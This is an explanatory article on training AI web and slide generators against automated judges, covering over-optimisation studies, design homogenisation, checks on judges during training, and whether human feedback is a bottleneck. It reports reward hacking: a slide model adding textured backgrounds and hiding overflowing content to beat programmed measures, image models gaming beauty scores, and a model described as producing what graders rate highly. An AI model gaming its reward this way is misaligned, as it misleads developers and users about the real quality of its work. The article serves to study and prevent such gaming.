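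Training directly on the expert's scores raised the average by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans, but needed on the order of 100,000 expert judgements. Ye and Benton treated those gains as the maximum. Training against the unimproved judge achieved 8% of the maximum gain for stories and 39% for research plans before the expert's scores began to fall.

Their first method had four steps:

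1. Train the model against the judge for 50 steps.
2. Have the expert score 100 new outputs.
3. If the expert's scores have clearly fallen, stop and collect fresh written feedback.
4. Use the feedback to rewrite the judge's instructions, then resume training.

This recovered only about 35% of the gain, though it needed 50 times fewer expert judgements for stories and 30 times fewer for plans. For plans, it did no better than the unimproved judge. After the first repair, new instructions made little difference.

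Retraining the judge on the expert's critiques worked much better. Here Ye and Benton updated the judge at fixed intervals, without waiting for scores to fall. The story model recovered about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements, and the full gain with 3 times fewer. The research-planning model recovered the full gain with 10 times fewer.

The expert's written feedback mattered. A judge that learned only from the expert's scores was over-optimised within 200 steps of every update, even with as much data as the most heavily trained version. A judge that learned only from the written feedback did as well as one that learned from both. This strengthens the case for collecting designers' comments, although they did little for the generators in Apple's study when the team reduced them to preference pairs.

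It is uncertain how much of the savings would carry over to human experts. An AI expert gives fairly consistent opinions (its scores for the same story typically varied by 4 or 5 points), whereas two designers often disagree about the same page, so a judge would probably need more critiques to learn from designers. In the research task, the expert and the judge were also both Claude models, which may have made the expert's opinions easier to imitate. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

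The version that recovered 80% with the fewest critiques started with 3,000 and added 1,500 after every 500 steps, for a total of 7,500 after three updates. Apple's designers took about 1.45 minutes for each set of comments, so at their pace 7,500 would take about 181 hours. At the roughly 34 minutes per screen in *UICrit*, they would take about 4,250 hours. Collecting far fewer might be counterproductive, because retraining the story judge on a small number of critiques made it agree less with the expert.

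### The price of watching

Ye and Benton's first method used most of its expert judgements to detect over-optimisation and to choose between versions of the judge's instructions. With 100 checks every 50 steps, monitoring a 1,000-step run takes 2,000 expert judgements. If designers made quick comparisons at 12.5 seconds each, the work would take about 7 hours and cost $350 at $50 an hour. At 76 seconds each, the time assumed earlier for using a site, it would take 42 hours and cost $2,100. Five votes on each pair would raise the costs to about $1,700 and $10,600.

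A developer with that much money could easily pay for the checks, but would also need designers to be available 20 times during a run. Skipping checks is risky because the point at which quality began to fall varied a good deal, even between runs that differed only by chance. Ye and Benton also found over-optimisation hard to reverse, so developers should save copies of the generator throughout the run so they can return to an earlier one.

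Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the team measures how likely the same model would have been to write them without it. In all four of the main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. But the measure tracks how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so if the rubric leaves out something important, the measure will keep rising along with the reward.

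### Slides with textured backgrounds

Neither study was about design, but there is some direct evidence from slides, which models often write in the same code as web pages. *AeSlides* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on four measures that programs could calculate: the slide's proportions, its empty space, overlapping elements and visual balance.

The model found ways to cheat on two of the measures. The program treated an area as empty if its pixels varied little, so the model added textured backgrounds and pictures. To fit the standard format, the model hid content that overflowed the edge instead of writing less. On a checkout page, this could hide the pay button. The team first tried penalising such tricks, but the model quickly abandoned whole types of layout. The team then changed the measures so that the programs removed background pictures, blurred textures and ignored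 the code that hid the overflow.

Verifiable rewards can also fail, because a program can reliably calculate a number that only roughly tracks quality. The advantage of a program is that developers can find the fault and fix it. Partly for this reason, *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026) also scores slides with programmed measures, to avoid what it calls "the instability of learned critics".

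Pan and colleagues also tested training without a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves further from its starting behaviour. The measured scores improved a good deal. For example, 95% of slides had the right proportions, compared with 85% with the penalty. But the model relied on a few safe templates and no longer produced most of its earlier designs.

The paper's evidence against AI judges is less convincing. GPT-5-mini gave 4.75 out of 5 to slides from a model trained on its scores, and 4.73 to slides from a model trained on programmed measures. People rated the second model's slides higher, at 3.44 to 3.35. Pan and colleagues see signs of over-optimisation here, but both gaps are small, and people still rated the first model slightly above the untrained one (3.31). GPT-5-mini may simply have been an uninformative judge. In about 30% of groups it gave every slide the same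 score, so the model learned nothing from those groups.

The problem is clearer in image generators. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training on scores for beauty or human preference leads to flawed, unrealistic images that still score highly. Combining several judges only partly solved this, but adding a small judge trained to spot the flaws reduced it significantly.

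Other studies looked for over-optimisation and found little. *UI2Code^N* (2025) trained a model on how closely its pages matched screenshots. The model could have fixed every element to exact coordinates, which can match a screenshot but break on another screen. The share of such code stayed low. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) compared an AI judge's verdicts with people's at each stage of training. The judge and the people agreed on 100% of the untrained model's animations, 88.2% after it had learned from examples and 88.7% after reinforcement learning. Agreement was probably perfect at first because the untrained model failed in obvious ways. It is reassuring that agreement did not fall further during reinforcement learning, although checking one model took about 30 hours.

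Some developers of interface generators have tried to prevent the problem. In *ReLook*, Li and colleagues gave a score of zero to pages that failed to render, partly because their judge might overrate malformed code. *WebUIProof* adds a small bonus for richer code to discourage sparse pages that only "look okay", though a generator could also earn that bonus by adding needless components. *CogEvol* (2026), which generates lessons and interactive pages, shows its visual judges only the rendered page and test results, so the generator can't raise its score by describing features it never built.

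### Why AI-made pages look alike

Over-optimisation may also make designs more alike. In the adriankrebs.ch blog post *Scoring Show HN submissions for AI design patterns*, designers list signs of an AI-made page, including the Inter typeface, a particular purple, gradients on everything, coloured glows and a centred headline. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents*, a 2026 paper from Google Labs by Zhang, Bui and colleagues, reports that repeated runs of the same request often give nearly identical colours, fonts and styling.

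Training against an automated judge can make designs uniform even when the judge is accurate. Suppose that 60% of people prefer light checkout pages and 40% prefer dark ones, and that a reward model has learned this perfectly. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, light pages score about 0.4 higher. A generator trained only to maximise its score will then make every page light, and 40% of people will never see the kind they prefer.

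A KL penalty limits this effect. In the standard formula, the generator's final odds of making a light page are

final odds = starting odds × e^(score gap / penalty weight)

If the generator starts with equal numbers of light and dark pages and the penalty's weight is 1, it ends up with 60% light pages, matching people's preferences. If the weight is 0.1, it ends up with 98%. GRPO rescales the scores, so the exact figures would differ in practice. A weak penalty can therefore turn a mild majority preference into a style used on nearly every page.

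It is unclear how much of the sameness in AI-made pages comes from training on preferences. Zhang and colleagues also mention that training data may teach models to favour conventional answers. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (2026) examines where sameness could enter the process and why people without design training accept a tool's default output, but it analyses these risks without measuring them. Sameness also has causes unrelated to AI design tools. The Conversation's *Yes, websites really are starting to look more similar* describes research prompted by earlier complaints about large photographs with text on top and menus behind three horizontal lines.

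Zhang and colleagues made a model's pages more varied without retraining it. Before writing any code, the model proposed three themes, from conventional to experimental, and a separate program chose one at random. The average similarity between screenshots fell from 0.68 to as low as 0.54. An AI judge preferred the ordinary pages at four of the five settings, though usually by a small margin.

The team then ran a 54-day live test that varied both themes and pictures. In separate comparisons at the same settings, the AI judge had slightly preferred the ordinary pages to those with varied themes or varied pictures. But users asked for corrections about equally often, in 37.9% of conversations with ordinary pages and 38.1% with varied ones. The results aren't strictly comparable, because the live test made both changes at once. Still, a generator trained on that judge would probably have learned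 to stick to the usual look, despite little sign that users preferred it.

### Testing a judge before and during training

A developer can check a judge of checkout pages in six steps:

1. Collect new pages from the current generator, with several attempts at each request, as in training. In Ye and Benton's experiments, a judge that had learned only from the untrained model's stories could not take a fresh copy of the model to the full gain, while judges updated on later stories could.
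2. Find people who had no part in training the judge or writing its rubric. For a checkout page, these should include ordinary shoppers as well as designers.
3. Show them pairs of pages in random order, without the judge's scores, and let them use the pages. With five votes on each pair, the developer can compare how often the judge and a single person match the majority of the others.
4. Include pairs that set the judge's highest-scoring pages against average ones. Overrated pages collect at the top, so a judge can agree with people in general and still be wrong about its favourites.
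5. Change some pages on purpose. The score should fall if the total disappears or the pay button stops working, and should not rise because of a textured background.
6. Repeat the blind comparisons during training, and stop when people's verdicts turn against the generator, whatever the judge's score is doing.

The judge's scores can also be checked against real tasks. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) has an AI model write a program that operates each generated interface, then tests whether the user's submission leads to the right final action. It treats a reward of 0.5 or more as a prediction of success and uses the wrong predictions to revise the judging criteria and the scoring rules.

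The stopping rule in step 6 should allow for chance. Suppose that every 50 steps, people compare 100 pages from the current generator with 100 from the best saved copy. If the two are equally good, the current one will win 40 or fewer comparisons about 3% of the time. Over 20 checks, a rule that stopped training at 40 or fewer wins would have a 44% chance of a false alarm. Requiring a second set of 100 comparisons to confirm the result would reduce this to under 2%.

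The rule would catch large declines quickly and small ones slowly. If the current generator's true win rate against the saved copy is 35%, a single check has about an 88% chance of raising the alarm. If the rate is 45%, the chance is about 18%. The developer should keep comparing against the same saved copy until a later one clearly beats it, so that small declines accumulate until a check can detect them. When an alarm is confirmed, the developer should go back to the saved copy, then update the judge with fresh feedback and test it again before resuming training.

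The final evaluation needs new people and new requests. Picking the best of 20 copies by their results in these checks would make that copy look about 9 percentage points better than it is, even if all 20 were equally good.

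## Whether scarce human judgement is holding back progress

People who call human judgement a bottleneck in training AI on design may mean that models are worse at design than at code, that they are improving more slowly at it, or that more human feedback would speed them up. One of these claims can be true when another is false. For example, a model could be poor at design but improving fast, with or without people's help.

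### What people in the debate believe

Edwin Chen, who runs Surge, thinks people have to teach models taste. "You're teaching them what they care about," he told Fast Company. He said many in the industry are wrong to expect that a model will reason its way to tasteful work once rubrics and benchmarks have made it smart enough. He still calls it inevitable that models will have taste very soon. Ben Huffman of Contra doubts that a model can have taste at all.

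Thais Castello Branco, the founder of Taste Labs, argues that "capability follows measurability", so the task is to make more of design measurable. For example, a judge can check a new page against the colours, typography and spacing that designers have usually already chosen for a company's brand, whereas asking whether the page is great is too vague. She would leave style, creativity and fit with the occasion to people, because she thinks human taste is still ahead of AI judges there.

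All three sell human feedback. Ahmad Moussa (2026), in *LLMs don't have Taste Buds*, argues that the AI industry uses "taste" in its marketing to signal an advantage over competitors. The sellers may still be right, but their commercial interest is a good reason to look for evidence from elsewhere.

In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Benjamin Todd (2026) says people who make the bottleneck argument mistake weaker performance for slow improvement. He estimates that models are only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify. He thinks they should catch up, mainly because verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work but take longer, and because skill gained on checkable tasks carries over to others. He expects four more years of current trends to produce AI that is superhuman at many of these tasks, but allows that AI may be improving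 more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing.

Alternatively, better automated judges might remove the need for most human labels. Ye and Benton's experiments give this some support, because retraining the judge greatly reduced the number of expert judgements needed, but their expert was itself an AI model. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* also notes that AI judges' scores tend to bunch towards the middle, which makes similar pages hard to tell apart.

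### Whether models are worse at design than at code

Design and code have no common scale, so it makes sense to compare models with professionals in each field. Ben Blumenrose, a designer for two decades who now invests in design companies, told Fast Company that he can still distinguish a professional's website from a model's. He also said the results were "five times better" than a year earlier, and that in six months to a year he would probably find it very hard to tell the difference. Figma's AI research lead, Sumithra Bhakthavatsalam, said that off-the-shelf models often cannot judge design quality reliably.

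These are informed opinions, but they mostly concern how a page looks. On the *WebRISE* benchmark, one model scored far higher for appearance than for making each action lead to the right result. A model may therefore produce a good-looking checkout page more easily than a working one, even though functionality is the part a program can check.

Models also fall short of professionals at work that has little to do with visual taste. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation where she works. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. So even if designers are clearly better than models, the gap may come less from taste than from the general difficulty of doing a whole job well.

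### Ratings for web pages, from 2025 to 2026

Arena has no continuous series of ratings covering all of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led the original WebDev Arena early that year with an average win rate of 76%, according to Vichare and colleagues. Briefly's *Code Arena Launches as a New Benchmark for Real-World AI Coding Performance* reports that Code Arena started a new leaderboard when it opened in November, without merging the earlier votes. Win rates can't be used to compare models across the two leaderboards because they depend on the opponents each model faced. For example, the leader on Design Arena's combined board in November 2026 won only 69% of its comparisons, though it was surely better at design than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

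The new WebDev board shows a clear rise.

| Date | Top score | Expected wins against December's leader, if the scale did not change |
|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2025 | 1,518 | – |
| 9 January 2026 | 1,511 | 49% |
| 5 June 2026 | 1,567 | 57% |
| 19 June 2026 | 1,654 | 69% |

The scale changed only slightly over the periods that can be checked. Arena recalculates all the ratings together, so a model's score can move even when it gets almost no new votes. One OpenAI model had 1,646 votes in LMArena's December table and 1,647 in the January one, yet its score fell from 1,485 to 1,481. Judging by developers and vote counts, seven models near the top appear in both tables. Each lost between 2 and 13 points, which also explains why the top score fell in January. Five models appear in Arena's lists for both 5 and 19 June, and their scores fell by about 6 points on average.

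If older models kept losing points at the winter rate, December's leader would have been at about 1,470 by mid-June, and the new leader would win about 74% of comparisons with it. The 69% estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, unless the scale moved the other way in the spring.

The top score increased by 49 points in almost six months, then by another 87 in two weeks when Claude Fable 5 joined Arena's board. Openly licensed models improved more. The best of them had 1,368 points in December, and GLM-5.2 had 1,593 in June. If the scale did not change, GLM-5.2 would win about 79% of comparisons with December's best open model. But developers who are behind can learn from the leaders' published outputs, so these gains do not show how much human feedback they needed.

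In September, new models were still rising quickly in the rankings. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that four new models from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu had entered the top 15 for front-end development in one week, one of them in fourth place. In a separate coding ranking, Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 were within a point of one another, although in June Fable 5 had scored 87 points more than a version of Opus 4.7 on the WebDev board. IT之家 warns against comparing scores between boards, which have different voters and requests. Still, nothing in these votes suggests that models are improving more slowly at web pages than at code.

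However, people voting in Code Arena judge both how an app looks and whether it works, so better code raises the ratings too. Developers also improve their models' general abilities at the same time as they buy design feedback, so rising ratings fit both Chen's view and Todd's.

### How much carries over from checkable tasks

Apple's study offers some evidence that skill at coding carries over to design, because Qwen3-Coder without Apple's design training beat the older Qwen2.5-Coder with it. But Alibaba, which makes both models, may have trained the newer one on web pages or on people's preferences about them. The test therefore shows that Apple's feedback was not essential, but it does not establish that coding skill led to the better designs.

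Comparing models released in the same year is less encouraging. According to Hong, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's general index, but they came third and seventh on Design Arena's combined board of 20 November, which Rozier reproduces. Claude Opus 5.5 came first and GPT-6 Astra second. GPT-6 Astra was rated at least 63 points above its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which implies that it would win about 59% of direct comparisons between the two. GPT-6.2 Astra had only just come out, so its rating may have been based on few votes. The order could also depend on settings, since Rozier's table lists different effort levels for different models.

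Other users had similar complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes the feedback on the model as mostly negative. He writes that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the launch that the company had more to do to make its models "nice to work with" and would prioritise it. Mowshowitz is summarising reactions rather than measuring them, but Altman had little reason to admit the problem if it weren't real.

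General progress in AI models probably carries over to interface design, but only loosely. A model that gets better at code will build fewer broken pages and follow longer requests, and voters favor both. It may improve much less at the choices that make one working checkout page better than another. Design has improved alongside general ability over several generations of models, but from one release to the next, one can improve while the other gets worse.

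### Anthropic's benchmark for judging research proposals

Choosing between research proposals also takes expert judgement, and no program can check the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), an Anthropic benchmark unrelated to the graphic design study of the same name, tested how well models make this choice. For each research question, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote several proposals for AI safety studies. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were.

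The researchers' first opinions were nearly useless as labels. Two people who had not spoken to each other agreed on only 53% of pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. The team made the labels usable in three steps:

1. Four researchers scored the same proposals alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.
2. The team kept only the preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion. Agreement rose to 68%.
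3. It then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

The team compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other discussion, so the increase can't come from colleagues giving in to each other. Some disagreements were about substance, such as whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

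A design team could copy this procedure by having four designers score the same checkout pages, discuss them in pairs and score them again. This would catch a designer who had missed the delivery charge. It would probably help less when one designer likes dense pages and another likes sparse ones, since neither has misread anything. Filtering for wide gaps also makes the test cleaner by removing close calls, but a generator in training mostly produces close calls.

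The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Most other models scored near chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did well on general tests of AI agents. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so Fable 5 was clearly below the researchers' 77% but not clearly above guessing. If ten models had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 58% on average.

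Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different research questions. If those 74 are part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing. Baig, Joren and Benton found some evidence that when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. The sample is tiny, but this weakness would matter for training a model to generate checkout pages, because the judge has to compare attempts at the same request.

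The benchmark has only 92 pairs, so a difference of less than about 14 points between two models could easily be luck. This makes it hard to tell whether newer models are better at this. A reader of the benchmark's announcement on LessWrong, an online forum, objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers could at least talk to a colleague, while each model judged alone.

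### Rising scores on other tests of judgement

Todd cites several tests on which models have improved steadily. One of them, LMCA, compares models' and experts' scores for more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. GPT-5.4 completed none of a set of realistic legal tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% of them in November. Ratings for creative writing have also risen, apart from a dip with Claude Opus 4.8.

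LMCA is the most direct evidence against a pessimistic reading of Anthropic's result, because it also measures agreement with experts and has far more items. The legal scores rose quickly from a very low base, though the best model still failed about five tasks in six. Todd also points to the growing sales of books written partly by AI, but sales depend on price and volume as well as quality.

Any list of skills with rising scores leaves out the skills that are hardest to measure. Todd says he included all the examples he could find, but they could only come from skills that someone has found a way to score. The same problem affects Wei's observation that AI has solved most benchmarks.

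Todd's best evidence on research taste is *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), which gives a model a fixed problem in AI research and asks it to plan a series of experiments for a separate coding agent to carry out. A model that matches an expert's score with half the compute counts as having twice the expert's taste. Across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's run. The confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was ahead, but possibly by only a little.

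How fast models are improving on this test depends heavily on the measure used. Measured by computing saved, the best models' taste has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Measured by the final score on the tasks, it has doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Over a year, the first rate gives a 16-fold improvement and the second about 1.8-fold. Todd mentions only the acceleration. Arena ratings are similarly ambiguous, since a 69% win rate means people usually prefer the newer page but doesn't measure how much better it is.

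Sherburn defines research taste as including the choice of interesting problems, but the benchmark doesn't test that part. Studies that test it have found models weaker there. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far short on concrete approaches. That test may be too harsh, because it gives no credit for a good idea that nobody pursued.

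Models therefore seem to do best when someone else has set the goal and an experiment can measure the result as a number, as with reducing failed purchases on a checkout page. Deciding whether the shop should feel luxurious or cheap and cheerful is closer to choosing a research question, where models still lag.

### Whether more human feedback would speed things up

Laboratories rarely publish how much human feedback on design they use, so outsiders must infer its value from other evidence. Design tool companies say a little more. Figma's research team collects examples of "great" and "good" work from the company's own designers, according to Fast Company, and uses them to train models for quality, variety and an understanding of customers' design systems. The team also trains the models to overthink less during design work. Krea, which makes image and video generators, has gathered millions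 of references on subjects such as film angles and building materials, and gets feedback from an architecture firm. Neither company gives measurements comparing models with and without this data.

The leading laboratories buy preference data from arenas and expert feedback from firms such as Surge, so they presumably expect the data and feedback to help. They may also be paying to find out early how a model will rank.

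Money is unlikely to be the limit, since even 100,000 edits by the most expensive designers would cost only about $1.4 million in wages. Hiring good designers quickly is harder, and so is knowing what to ask them. In Apple's study, designers' sketches improved the generator, while six times as many rankings did not. Anthropic likewise got better labels by spending more time on each judgement and discarding most of the results.

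Laboratories also need to know which feedback worked so they can decide whether to collect more of it, but Castello Branco's firm can't always trace this.

Better judges could reduce the number of labels each round of training needs, but training would still need some human judgement. Nick Heiner of Surge told Fast Company that if AI is meant to serve people, people have to say what they want from it. Their preferences also change. Castello Branco notes that good design today differs from good design five years ago, and Blumenrose expects more elaborate and personal websites as designers do things that models can't or won't. A judge trained on this year's checkout pages will need new human labels in a few years, though perhaps not many.

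Present evidence shows that human feedback can improve a generator's designs, but not that a shortage of it is slowing the best models. Apple's sketches improved the newer Qwen3-Coder as well as the older model, so general progress had not made them redundant. The study did not test whether ten times as many sketches would have helped further. A developer could find out by training copies of one strong generator on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 designers' edits, and giving another copy the same amount of extra training on checkable coding tasks. Independent designers and shoppers would then compare the results blind. If the copy trained on code improved as much as the others, that would support Todd's account of carry-over for design. If quality kept rising with the number of edits, designers' time would be the bottleneck.
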